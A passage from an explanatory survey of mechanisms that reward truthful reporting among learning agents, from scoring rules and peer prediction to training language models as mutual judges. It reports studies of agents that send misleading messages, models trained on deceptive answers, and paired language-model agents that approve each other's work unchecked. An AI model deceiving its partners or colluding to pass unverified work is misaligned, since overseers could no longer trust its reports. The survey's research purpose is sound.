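| Rest of the team | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Selfish agent | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| **After the team has adapted** | | | |
| Rest of the team | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| Selfish agent | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |

Without messages, the selfish agent earned less than the others. Messages more than doubled its earnings in every task and more than tripled them in split coverage. To see how, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate program to reconstruct from an agent's message what that agent had seen. The program worked well for the cooperative agents and badly for the selfish one, whose messages misrepresented which cells it had covered. The other agents' estimates of what the team had covered then became wrong too.

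The selfish agent was rewarded only for its own performance, not for harming the team, but misleading the others left it more cells or free paths. When the researchers physically separated the agents so that they no longer competed for anything, the ability to send messages made no difference to the results.

The advantage disappeared once the team could learn again. The selfish agent then earned less than it had without messages, and the team recovered most of its losses, though its return in the coverage task stayed about 9 per cent below the original. These results show that a team that has stopped learning is easy to exploit, but Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both sides keep adapting for future work.

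Later researchers built defences that do not require retraining the team against each new liar. *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys several of them. In one, called ADMAC, an agent scores each message's reliability from 0 to 1, based partly on its own observations, and gives unreliable messages less weight in its decisions. Another detects suspicious messages and tries to reconstruct their original content. A third trains the team against a varied set of attackers.

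### Free-riding on shared information

An agent can also exploit others without sending false messages. Suppose several delivery robots share what they learn about the roads. Trying an unfamiliar road may waste time, so each robot would prefer the others to do it. If they all wait, none of them learns about the unfamiliar roads.

*Collaborative Learning under Strategic Behavior* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and learns their average rewards by trying them. All the agents face the same task and send their estimates to a coordinator, which shares the combined data with them. An agent's regret is the reward it loses by not taking the best available action every time. If *M* agents share the exploration honestly, the bound on each one's regret falls by a factor of about √*M*, so with nine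 agents the bound is about a third of what it would be for an agent working alone.

The coordinator cannot see an agent's actions or rewards. But the agents are supposed to follow a rule that fixes their actions between reports, so the coordinator can work out how much data an honest agent would have. It compares the agent's estimate with one based on the other agents' new data, which the agent has not seen yet. An agent that has explored too little has a noisier estimate, which tends to be further from the coordinator's.

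The coordinator scales each part of this difference to give a number *z*, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 if everyone is honest. If one agent free-rides while the others are honest, the variance of at least one of its numbers is above 1. The penalty for each number is

√(2π) × |*z*| × exp(*z*²/2) / (1 + *z*²)^(1 + *c*) − 1/*c*,

where *c* is a small positive constant, and the agent pays the average over all its numbers. Large values of *z* bring enormous penalties, but for an honest agent they become rare at just the rate that offsets the factor exp(*z*²/2). What remains averages 1/*c*, so the expected penalty is exactly zero. If the variance is even slightly above 1, large values are too common and the expected penalty is infinite. Adding a constant error to a report has the same effect if the others report honestly.

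Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the agents keep the full √*M* benefit of working together. But the infinite average depends on rare fines of unlimited size, which no real operator could collect. In one of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' simulations of the rule, ten agents recommended films over 4,096 rounds, using MovieLens ratings data. One free-rider always picked the film that already looked best. It had less regret than the honest agents, but its penalties left it worse off overall.

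In further tests with artificial data, the rule still heavily penalized a free-rider that did three quarters of its share of the exploration. When the free-rider did 90 per cent or more, the rule could no longer reliably distinguish it from an honest agent. The rule also heavily penalized honest agents when the rewards were much noisier than the coordinator had assumed.

This is incentive compatibility in the weak sense. For a single round of reports, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that no equilibrium includes free-riding, but they could not rule out equilibria in which all the agents add the same error to their reports. The coordinator judges each agent only against the others, so it cannot detect an error they all share. In this task, a shared error also misleads the agents about which actions are best, so they have no incentive to add one, whereas the two robots at the bridge lost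 nothing by agreeing on a false report.

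## Paying for truthful reports by comparing them

A designer who will eventually see the truth doesn't need to compare agents. Suppose a robot believes there is a 70 per cent chance that a bridge will be clear tomorrow. The designer can look at the bridge tomorrow and pay the robot for its forecast using a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. Some scoring rules reward exaggeration. If the payment equals the probability the robot gave to the actual outcome, an honest forecast earns 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100 per cent earns 0.70.

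Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters expect the highest score when they state the probabilities they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. One example is the quadratic rule, which for two outcomes pays

1 − 2(1 − *q*)²,

where *q* is the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The robot now expects 0.58 from forecasting 70 per cent, 0.50 from forecasting 50 per cent and 0.40 from forecasting 100 per cent. Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic rule, pays the natural logarithm of *q*.

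These payments don't depend on what other agents report, so honesty is a dominant strategy for any agent that cares only about its average payment. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, therefore recommends scoring against the truth wherever it is available. The designer can check only one in ten reports at random and pay ten times as much for those, which keeps the average payments the same.

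### Scoring a report against another report

Often the designer can't verify agents' reports and can only compare them with each other. The simplest approach is to pay agents when their reports match, but this discourages anyone from reporting something unusual. Lehmann describes two people labelling the same photograph of a lynx. One of them recognises it as an Iberian lynx but doubts that the other will, and so is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx".

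*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced a method called peer prediction that avoids this problem. The agent reports only its signal, and the designer works out what an agent with that signal should expect another agent to report. The designer then uses a proper scoring rule to score this forecast against the other agent's actual report.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85 per cent of buyers and a bad one satisfies 45 per cent. A dissatisfied buyer should conclude that the product is probably bad, but the chance that the next buyer will be satisfied is still 54 per cent. Under simple matching, the dissatisfied buyer would therefore claim to be satisfied. Peer prediction would score that claim as a 71 per cent forecast that the next buyer will be satisfied, which is the forecast a satisfied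 buyer should make. With the logarithmic rule, the honest report has an expected score of −0.69 and the false one −0.75. The designer can add a constant to make the payments positive without changing the incentives.

This works only if the agents' signals are correlated, so that agents with different signals have different expectations about the others' signals. Miller and colleagues show that, except by coincidence, this condition holds when different types of product produce different patterns of signals.

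The designer and the agents must also share prior beliefs, here about how common good products are and how often each type satisfies. An agent that knows something the designer doesn't may misreport its signal to bring the designer's forecast closer to its own. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a review panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. They suggest letting agents report their prior beliefs separately, preferably before they see the product.

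Finally, the other agent must be honest. The scoring rule uses its report in place of a real outcome, so if the agent is dishonest, a forecast of its honest report is scored against a dishonest one. Peer prediction is therefore incentive-compatible only in the weak sense that honesty is an agent's best response when the other agent is honest.

An agent may also have an outside reason to lie, as the delivery robot did when misleading its rival was worth 5. The designer can outweigh such a gain by multiplying all the payments, if the designer knows how large the gain could be. Multiplying the payments can also make careful observation worth the effort for agents.

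### What the plumber's customers can gain by agreeing

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give the example of a customer, Alice, who hires a plumber. Four in five plumbers are good. A good plumber satisfies 90 per cent of customers and a bad one satisfies 15 per cent, so Alice has a 75 per cent chance of being satisfied. Afterwards she reports "good" or "bad" work to a website, which compares her report with one from another customer of the same plumber and pays her only if the two match.

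The website wants honesty to be worth 1 more than lying, whatever Alice experienced. If she is satisfied, she expects the other customer to be satisfied with probability 0.87. If she isn't, that probability falls to 0.39. Write *g* for the payment when both report "good" and *b* for the payment when both report "bad". The two conditions are

0.87*g* − 0.13*b* = 1

0.61*b* − 0.39*g* = 1

The solution is *g* = 1.54 and *b* = 2.62. Matching "bad" reports pay more because they are rarer. The table shows what Alice can expect if the other customer is honest.

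| Alice's experience | She reports "good" | She reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| Bad work | 0.60 | 1.60 |

In both rows, an honest report earns 1 more than a lie. Since Alice is satisfied three times out of four, honest customers earn 0.75 × 1.34 + 0.25 × 1.60, or about 1.40 on average. But if every customer always reports "bad", the reports always match and each customer earns 2.62. If they all report "good", each earns 1.54. Both outcomes pay more than honest reporting, and both are uninformative equilibria because a customer who reported differently from the others would earn nothing.

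Different payments would not solve this. Honest customers each earn *g*, *b* or nothing, so their average payment can't exceed the larger of *g* and *b*. Customers can always get that larger amount by agreeing to all give the answer that pays more. Jurca and Faltings proved that, with two possible signals, every incentive-compatible rule that compares each report with only one other has this weakness. Rules that compare each report with several others can do better against at least some coalitions.

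In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) slightly modified peer prediction and chose the scoring rule carefully, so that the truthful equilibrium pays more than every other equilibrium when there are two possible signals. The designer has to know the agents' prior beliefs, and one signal must be more common than the other.

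### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Honest customers agree more often when they describe the same plumber than when they describe two different ones, while customers who always say "bad" agree equally often in both cases. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh used this difference to design a payment rule for agents that report on several tasks. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues extended it to more than two signals in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), and named the new version the Correlated Agreement mechanism.

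In the earlier example, two robots pass the same bridge, which is clear on half of the days, and their sensors agree 80 per cent of the time. Suppose they report on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the designer picks Monday at random as the bonus day. Each robot earns 1 if their Monday reports match. The designer also compares A's report for Tuesday with B's report for Wednesday, and subtracts 1 from each robot's score if those match. Honest robots agree on 80 per cent of bonus days but only half the time across different days, so they earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average for each bonus day. Robots that always say "clear" match in both comparisons, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

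| A's strategy | B truthful | B reverses | B always "clear" | B always "blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "clear" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "blocked" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Constant reports are still an equilibrium, since a robot whose partner always reports "clear" earns 0 whatever it does. But they now earn less than truthful reports. Truthfulness isn't a dominant strategy, because the best response to a partner that reverses its reports is to reverse too. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) uses the term "dominantly truthful" for rules that do make truthfulness a dominant strategy.

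With more than two signals, paying only for exact matches can reward false reports. Suppose two people grade essays from 1 to 5. If one thinks an essay deserves a 1, the other is more likely than usual to think it deserves a 1 or a 2. The graders would match more often if both reported 1 whenever they thought 1 or 2, and the extra matches could outweigh the extra penalties. Shnayder and colleagues looked for correlations that would allow this in 325,523 assessments that students on online courses made of each other's work. Exact matching was safe for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more.

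Their mechanism therefore counts some different reports as agreeing. For each pair of signals *i* and *j*, it uses

Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(*i* and *j* on the same task) − P(*i*) × P(*j*).

Δ is positive if the two signals occur together more often than chance would produce. The mechanism treats two reports as agreeing whenever their Δ is positive, so reports of 1 and 2 may count as a match. An agent's expected pay is then the sum of Δ over all pairs of signals that lead to agreeing reports. If the agents are truthful, this sum includes every positive Δ and no negative ones, so no strategy can earn more. An agent that always gives the same report has an expected pay of zero, because each row and column of Δ adds up to zero.

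For the bridge, Δ is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 for each of the two matching pairs, which gives the 0.3 in the table.

Shnayder and colleagues distinguish two guarantees:

- A rule is strongly truthful if two truthful agents earn more on average than any other pair of strategies. The only exception is that agents who both relabel the signals in the same way may earn as much.
- A rule is informed truthful if no pair of strategies earns more than truth, and any pair in which at least one agent ignores its signal earns less.

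Correlated Agreement is always informed truthful. It is also strongly truthful for the bridge, but not in every case. If people are labelling photographs of animals, for example, "ape" and "monkey" may be correlated with exactly the same labels. The mechanism then treats them as interchangeable, so someone who writes "ape" for both loses nothing.

The designer needs to know only which pairs of signals are positively correlated, and can estimate this from the reports. To stop agents from influencing how they are scored, the designer splits the tasks in half and scores each half using the correlations found in the other. With enough tasks, the guarantee then holds approximately and with high probability. The number of tasks required grows with the cube of the number of signals.

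### Flipped reports and shared calendars

The table for the bridge has one equilibrium that pays exactly as much as truthful reporting, in which both robots reverse every report. No payment rule based only on the reports could prevent this. The bridge is clear half the time and the sensors are equally accurate on clear and blocked days, so reversed reports have exactly the same statistics as honest ones.

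If the bridge is clear on 70 per cent of days, robots that reverse their reports will report "blocked" on most days. The designer will notice this if they know how often the bridge is clear. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the robots are reversing their reports or the bridge is usually blocked. A rule that paid more for mostly "clear" reports would favour honesty at a bridge that is usually clear, but reversal at one that is usually blocked. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved more generally that if the designer doesn't know the agents' prior beliefs, no rule in a large class can pay strictly more for truthful reports than for every such relabelling in every setting.

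Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky because it requires extreme coordination. Shnayder and colleagues add that agents would gain nothing from it. Both points apply to agents who choose a strategy deliberately, but learners might drift into reversal if they happened to start close to it. The damage would be easy to repair, since reversed reports still contain all the information and the designer could learn to read them by checking the bridge on a few days.

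Shnayder and colleagues also discuss a more serious weakness. Their guarantees assume that agents can tell tasks apart only by their signals, but real tasks have many other features. Students could grade essays by length, for example, and people labelling photographs could go by the colour of the top-left pixel. The two robots could report "clear" on even dates and "blocked" on odd ones. Their reports would match on every bonus day and in about half of the comparisons across different days. They would earn about 0.5 per bonus day without looking at the bridge, compared with 0.3 for reporting truthfully.

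More accurate sensors would not make honesty the better strategy here, because honest robots would earn only 0.5 even with perfect sensors. Shuffling the tasks can help if agents see them only through the designer's system, but these robots can also check the date. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown, who also pointed out this problem, suggested checking a random share of reports against the truth.

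### An experiment with sweets

Miller and colleagues had admitted that raters could collude for higher payments. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested whether people would. The main experiment had 1,988 players, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

The players were children collecting sweets at Halloween. In each round, a group visited one of two equally likely kinds of house. M&M's made up 20 per cent of the sweets at one kind and 70 per cent at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown whether it was an M&M or a gummy bear. The clown paid the players according to how their claims compared. Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims.

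The researchers tried four versions of peer prediction. In the first two, each player's pay depended on one other player's claim. In the other two, it depended on the claims of all three other players, which let the researchers make unanimous reports less attractive.

| Version | Average pay if all are truthful | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium | Games that ended in the truthful equilibrium |
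|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.50 (M&M's) or 1.20 (gummy bears) | About 46% all claiming M&M's | About 5% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.50 for either | 36% all claiming gummy bears | Under 4% |
| 3 | About 0.90 | 0.80, and not an equilibrium | About 11% with random claims, under 5% with three players against one | None |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Under 2% all claiming M&M's | None |

In the first version, only 8 per cent of games began with everyone claiming M&M's. In the second version, players earned the same whether they all claimed M&M's or all claimed gummy bears, which was meant to make it harder to settle on one claim. But gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55 per cent of all sweets, and some players said in the exit survey that they had claimed gummy bears for this reason. The groups thus learned to coordinate on false reports without discussing it.

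The third and fourth versions mostly stopped players from making unanimous claims but did not make the players honest. In the third, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random. Gao and colleagues suggest that these players may not have known how to respond to such a complicated payment table.

Another 411 people played alone for a flat 0.90 per round, so they had nothing to gain by telling the truth. Two thirds of them still told the truth throughout, compared with only 15 to 20 per cent of players in the first, third and fourth versions of peer prediction.

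This comparison is not entirely fair to peer prediction. The players on flat pay had no group to coordinate with and saw nobody else's claims. Telling the truth also took no effort, since a player only had to name the sweet on the screen. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that peer prediction may be more useful where honest reporting is hard work, and that playing repeatedly with the same partners may have made coordination easier.

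Kong and colleagues also objected that the participants had seen the payments but had not been told that a truthful equilibrium existed. A real surveyor would have good reason to tell them. Doing so might have helped in the fourth version, where honest groups earned more than unanimous ones. The objection is a weaker defence of the first version, where a group that fully understood the rules would still have earned most by always claiming M&M's.

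Other experiments have had better results. Shnayder and colleagues mention a 2014 study by Boi Faltings, Pearl Pu and Bao Duy Tran in which uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem. That study had many possible answers, which made it harder for participants to settle on the same one. Lehmann describes a trial by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 participants made more accurate forecasts when their pay depended on how well they predicted the forecasts of a separate group of experts than when it did not depend on accuracy. The participants had little opportunity to collude because the experts were not paid to match them.

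Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this general kind and concluded that the evidence for their effect on honesty is sparse and mostly weak. He does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He mostly blames their complexity, since an incentive can't work on people who don't understand how their reports affect their pay.

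## Truth rewards built into training

A program in training can respond to an incentive without understanding it, because training shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. *Truthful Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2023) added a form of peer prediction to self-play, in which agents learn by interacting with copies of themselves.

### Scoring a message by the listener's action

Ohsawa's agents each see only part of their surroundings. Every time step of training goes as follows:

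1. Each agent updates its internal state, a string of 64 numbers that sums up what it has observed.
2. Each agent sends the others a message of the same length. An honest message is an exact copy of the internal state.
3. Each agent combines its own state with the messages it has received and chooses an action.
4. The training program scores every message by how well it predicted the listener's action. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the agents' common policy would give to that action on the basis of that message alone.
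5. For each listener, the program subtracts the average score from every agent's score, so that the results add up to zero. It multiplies them by a weight, *β*, and adds them to the agents' ordinary rewards.
6. The program adjusts the agents' network to make well-rewarded messages and actions more likely.

This is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to the listener's action instead of another agent's report. A listener with its own information will usually act on it, so its action tends to confirm true messages and contradict false ones.

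Suppose A and B both sent messages to C. The common policy would have taken C's action with probability 0.8 after A's message and 0.2 after B's. C sent no message to itself, so its score is 0, and the average of the three scores is −0.61.

| Agent | Score | Transfer before multiplying by *β* |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.22 | +0.39 |
| B | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| C | 0 | +0.61 |

B transfers a total of 1.00 to A and C, which changes each agent's share of the total reward but not the total.

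### A game with one hidden bit

Ohsawa illustrates the idea with a small game. A hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each of two agents learns it with probability *λ* and otherwise learns nothing. They exchange messages and then guess the state.

| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | Both earn *c* | A earns 1, B loses 1 |
| A is wrong | A loses 1, B earns 1 | Both earn 0 |

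A's message matters only when A knows the state and B doesn't. If B believes the message, A earns *c* by telling the truth and 1 by lying, so A does better by lying whenever *c* is below 1.

Now suppose A must pay B an amount *β* whenever B acts against A's message. If B knows the state, it guesses correctly whatever A says, so a lie costs A *β*. This happens with probability *λ*. With probability 1 − *λ*, B knows nothing and follows the message, and the lie gains A 1 − *c*. Honesty is the better choice if *βλ* is greater than (1 − *c*)(1 − *λ*), or

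*β* > (1 − *c*)(1 − *λ*)/*λ*.

With *c* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.8, the threshold is 0.125. Both agents know the state in 64 per cent of rounds and earn 1 in total. In 32 per cent only one knows, and they earn 1 in total if that agent tells the truth and 0 if it lies. In the other 4 per cent both guess and earn 0.25 in total on average. Honesty therefore raises the average total from 0.65 to 0.97.

The lower figure assumes that an agent keeps believing messages that are always false. If an uninformed agent ignored them and guessed, it would be right half the time, and the average total would be 0.81. The gain from honesty would then be 0.16, half the gain in Ohsawa's comparison.

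### Results in larger games

Ohsawa tested the method on IC3Net, an existing network design that lets agents withhold messages. In the predator-prey task, predators search a grid for prey they can see only at close range. Those that reach it share a reward, so a predator can gain by sending the others the wrong way. In the traffic task, cars that cannot see far have to cross junctions without colliding. In the StarCraft tasks, based on the video game, ten units search for an enemy or fight three opponents.

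The table gives average losses, so lower figures are better. Each comes from three runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Task | Ordinary self-play | Truthful Self-Play |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 3 agents | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 0.69 ± 0.14 |
| Predator-prey, 5 agents | 2.44 ± 0.18 | 2.34 ± 0.21 |
| Traffic, 5 cars | 4.35 ± 0.72 | 3.93 ± 1.46 |
| Traffic, 10 cars | 17.54 ± 6.44 | 12.83 ± 2.50 |
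| Traffic, 20 cars | 216 ± 132 | 133 ± 18 |
| StarCraft search | 2.28 ± 1.43 | 1.36 ± 0.11 |
| StarCraft combat | 3.82 ± 0.39 | 1.72 ± 1.55 |

All seven averages improved, but the ranges overlap in every task except three-agent predator-prey and StarCraft combat. Ohsawa also chose *β* = 10 as the best of four values, while ordinary self-play has no such setting to tune. The results are encouraging, but three runs are too few to say how large the benefit is.

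### Does truth lead to the best outcome?

Ohsawa's main theorem is that the method converges to the highest possible total reward in any game of this general type. The proof requires *β* to be greater than the most an agent's game reward can change per unit of change in its transfers. This bound is easy to calculate in the one-bit game but not in StarCraft, which is presumably why Ohsawa chose *β* by trial there.

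The proof also assumes that the objective has a single peak, so learning cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. Ohsawa derives this from the shape of the scoring rule as a function of the reported probabilities. That shape need not carry over when the objective is treated as a function of the weights of the neural network that produces those probabilities.

Finally, the proof requires the agents' rewards to be symmetric. Even then, the theorem is too strong as stated, because honest agents don't always reach the best outcome. Suppose two cars approach a junction that both can see perfectly. Each earns 2 if both slow down and 1 if both speed up. If only one speeds up, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Each car does better to speed up whatever the other does, so both speed up and earn a total of 2 instead of the 4 they would earn by slowing down. In this prisoner's dilemma, the rewards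 are symmetric and the cars have no information to hide from each other, but rewarding messages that predict actions gives neither car a reason to slow down.

All the agents also share one set of network weights. This lets the training program work out what a listener would do after a given message, and it means that every agent uses the same code in its messages. Two delivery robots from rival firms would have separate networks and perhaps different codes. Ohsawa's experiments don't test that case.

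### Who collects the transfers

The transfer rule creates two further problems that Ohsawa does not discuss. The first is that the listener both decides whether a message counts as wrong and collects money if it does.

In the one-bit game, suppose B knows that A's message is true. B gains *c* by acting on it. If B deliberately guesses wrong, it loses 1 in the game but gains *β*. B therefore does better by contradicting A if *β* is above 1 + *c*, which is 1.5 in the example. An uninformed B has less to lose, because A may have been guessing too, so it does better by contradicting A once *β* is above *λ*(1 + *c*), or 1.2.

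With *λ* = 0.8, any *β* between 0.125 and 1.2 makes both agents behave well. But if each agent knows the state only 20 per cent of the time, no single weight does, because A needs a *β* above 2 to be honest, while an uninformed B starts contradicting honest messages at 0.3. Ohsawa's calculation does not show this because it varies only the sender's messages and takes the listener's response as given, whereas independent learners would adjust both.

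The second problem is that the transfers do nothing to stop all the agents from colluding on a lie that benefits them in some other way. The transfers add up to zero, so the group as a whole can neither gain nor lose from them. This does remove one temptation, because the two robots at the bridge can no longer earn more of the designer's money by always saying "clear".

A smaller coalition can take money from outsiders. In the example with three agents, suppose B's message was honest and A and C collude. C deliberately takes the action that A's false message predicted. B then pays 1.00 × *β*, and the colluders collect all of it. They gain overall if this is more than they lose in the game from C's mistake.

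### Judges that judge each other

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to language models. One model answers questions, and three others judge whether each answer is correct. The judges' rewards depend only on how their verdicts compare with one another.

The program splits a batch of at least four questions in two. For each pair of judges and each half, it multiplies the number of answers both call correct by the number both call incorrect, then subtracts the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. The result is the determinant of the two-by-two table of the pair's verdicts. The program multiplies each pair's two determinants together, and a judge's reward is the sum of these products over all the other judges.

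Suppose this rule rewarded the two robots at the bridge for eight days of reports, split into two sets of four. If both are truthful, each determinant averages 1.8, so each robot's reward averages 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24. A's strategy multiplies the average determinant by a factor that doesn't depend on what B does. The factor is 1 for telling the truth, 0 for always saying "clear" and −1 for reversing every report. If A reverses one report in ten at random, the factor is 0.8 in each set, and A's average reward falls to 64 per cent of what it would get by being truthful.

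Every factor lies between −1 and 1, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. Ordinary peer prediction lacks this strong form of incentive compatibility. Chen and colleagues adapt the result from earlier work by Yuqing Kong. Truth need not be strictly better, however. Reversing every report earns as much, because two negative determinants have a positive product. If B always says "clear", A earns nothing, whatever it reports.

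The guarantee holds "whatever the others do" only under certain assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that the questions in a batch are similar and that each judge uses the same strategy on all of them. They also assume that the judges' strategies are independent and that their signals are independent given the truth. These assumptions exclude most forms of collusion. Chen and colleagues say that the rule discourages collusion, but their paper contains no theorem about coalitions.

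Two robots can earn more by both basing their reports on the calendar than by reporting honestly. Each set of four consecutive days then has two matching reports of each kind, so both determinants are 4 and each robot earns 16. Honest robots with perfect sensors would average only 9.

Language models might coordinate in a similar way by accident, for instance by approving longer answers. Separate models can learn the same mistakes from similar training data, although Chen and colleagues argue that their judges are independent because they run separately. In one of the paper's examples, all three judges accepted the claim that a mouse running from a coyote shows learned behaviour. Two still accepted it after the updates, so the majority verdict was still wrong.

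Chen and colleagues also prove that the judges' average regret approaches zero and that their strategies converge to a truthful equilibrium. The proofs keep each judge close to a truthful starting policy and assume that its reward has a convenient shape in that region. They therefore don't show where judges would end up if they started with a policy far from truthful.

In the experiments, the updates changed the judges' verdicts on particular questions but not the models' weights. The table gives the accuracy of the results in per cent. ARC covers school science, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

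| Test | Best single judge before | Majority vote before | Best rival method | Majority vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4 | 84.2 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9 | 70.7 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 50.8 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 17.4 | 9.2 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The gain over the best single judge was between 1 and 8 percentage points. On GPQA, the final score was below the 25 per cent that random guessing among four options would give. The experiments show models correcting each other's mistakes, but none of the judges had a reason to lie, so they don't test whether the rewards could overcome a motive to deceive.

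### Training on other models' answers

In 2026 several groups used comparisons between language models to train them. The method in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) is the closest to classical peer prediction. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after receiving a second participant's answer. The second participant's reward is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If such a model used the true accuracy of the robots' sensors, honest reports about the bridge would earn an average reward of 0.19, and constant reports would earn zero.

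To test the method, Qiu and colleagues first damaged a model with 8 billion parameters by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then scored answers with an expert model with only 135 million parameters and trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on quality ratings worked less well, even when the model giving the ratings was about 50 times larger than the expert.

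A weak expert can be an advantage because it can't work out the answer itself. It has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more. But the scores' correlation with accuracy varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. Their proof considers only one participant deceiving at a time, and they name collusion as an open problem. In a first test, they instructed one, two or three of four participants to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants tended to score better even when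 outnumbered, though the results were mixed with three deceivers.

These deceivers followed a common instruction but did not coordinate their answers or learn from their scores, as real colluders could. The test therefore shows that deceivers can win by numbers alone, but it does not show how much damage a coalition could do.

A simpler approach is to reward a model for agreeing with others. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares three rewards on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Rewarding answers that matched the consensus of other models raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for rewarding answers that matched the true ones. Rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own repeated answers added only 1.5 points, because a model tends to repeat its own errors. Each figure comes from a single training run.

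In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models answered mathematics problems in turn, each given the earlier answers. The last answer served as the reference. Each of the other models then trained on its own answer, with less weight if that answer already helped to predict the reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems. Despite its name, the method does not reward models for truthful reports, and it has no guarantee against misreporting. Models given each other's answers can also agree by copying.

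### Rewards that don't depend on agreement

Another option is to stop rewards from shaping the messages at all. In an experiment in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one agent knew the state and another didn't, and the informed agent gained nothing by sharing what it knew. Agents that learned their messages from reward did no better than agents without communication, but agents shared the information when their messages developed separately from reward. The informed agent had no reason to lie, so the experiment doesn't test resistance to deception.

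If the developer knows the truth during training, it can reward true messages directly. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave each agent part of a table of ratings and asked the team to find the best option. A true statement earns a larger reward if it makes the correct option seem more likely to the listeners. For example, a statement that raises this probability from a quarter to a half for two listeners earns one bit for each, or two in total. The agent must also have evidence for the statement, so a lucky guess earns no such reward and a made-up claim brings a penalty. After this training, three models improved on all seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks. The agents were copies of one model working for a common goal, so the results don't show whether they would remain truthful if their interests conflicted.

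Rewarding correct conclusions is not enough if agents can reach them without checking. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that did tasks and reviewed each other's work over ten rounds. The rules allowed an agent to accept work only after reading its complete log. In the main test, the message limit made it impossible to send the log, so the agents should have rejected everything. But the feedback told them whether the work had been correct, which it was 87 per cent of the time, so an agent that followed the rule usually saw its rejection contradicted.

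Before training, both agents accepted work without the log in 65 per cent of rounds. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, since both agents earn more and nobody checks the work. It needs little coordination, though, because each agent would gain by accepting regardless of what the other did. A penalty for accepting bad work would have to be large to deter this. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, the extra penalty must exceed 11 when 87 per cent of the work is correct, and the required penalty grows without limit as the work improves.

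Luo and colleagues instead based the training reward on evidence. An agent with the complete log earns 1 for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it earns 0 for rejecting and loses 1 for accepting, even if the work is good. After training, both agents accepted without the log in only 1 per cent of rounds, and they did their own tasks about as well as before. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 per cent for an untrained agent in the same position.

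This reward does not depend on whether two agents agree, so they cannot earn it by coordinating their verdicts. But it requires a record that the developer can check. Luo and colleagues had the original logs, whereas the designer at the bridge has only the robots' reports of what their sensors showed.

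## What collusion is, and which coalitions a payment rule can withstand

Luo and colleagues called it "collusion" when two language-model agents approved each other's work without reading the logs. Other researchers use the word only for secret coordination. The definition matters because no payment rule can withstand every kind of joint misbehaviour.

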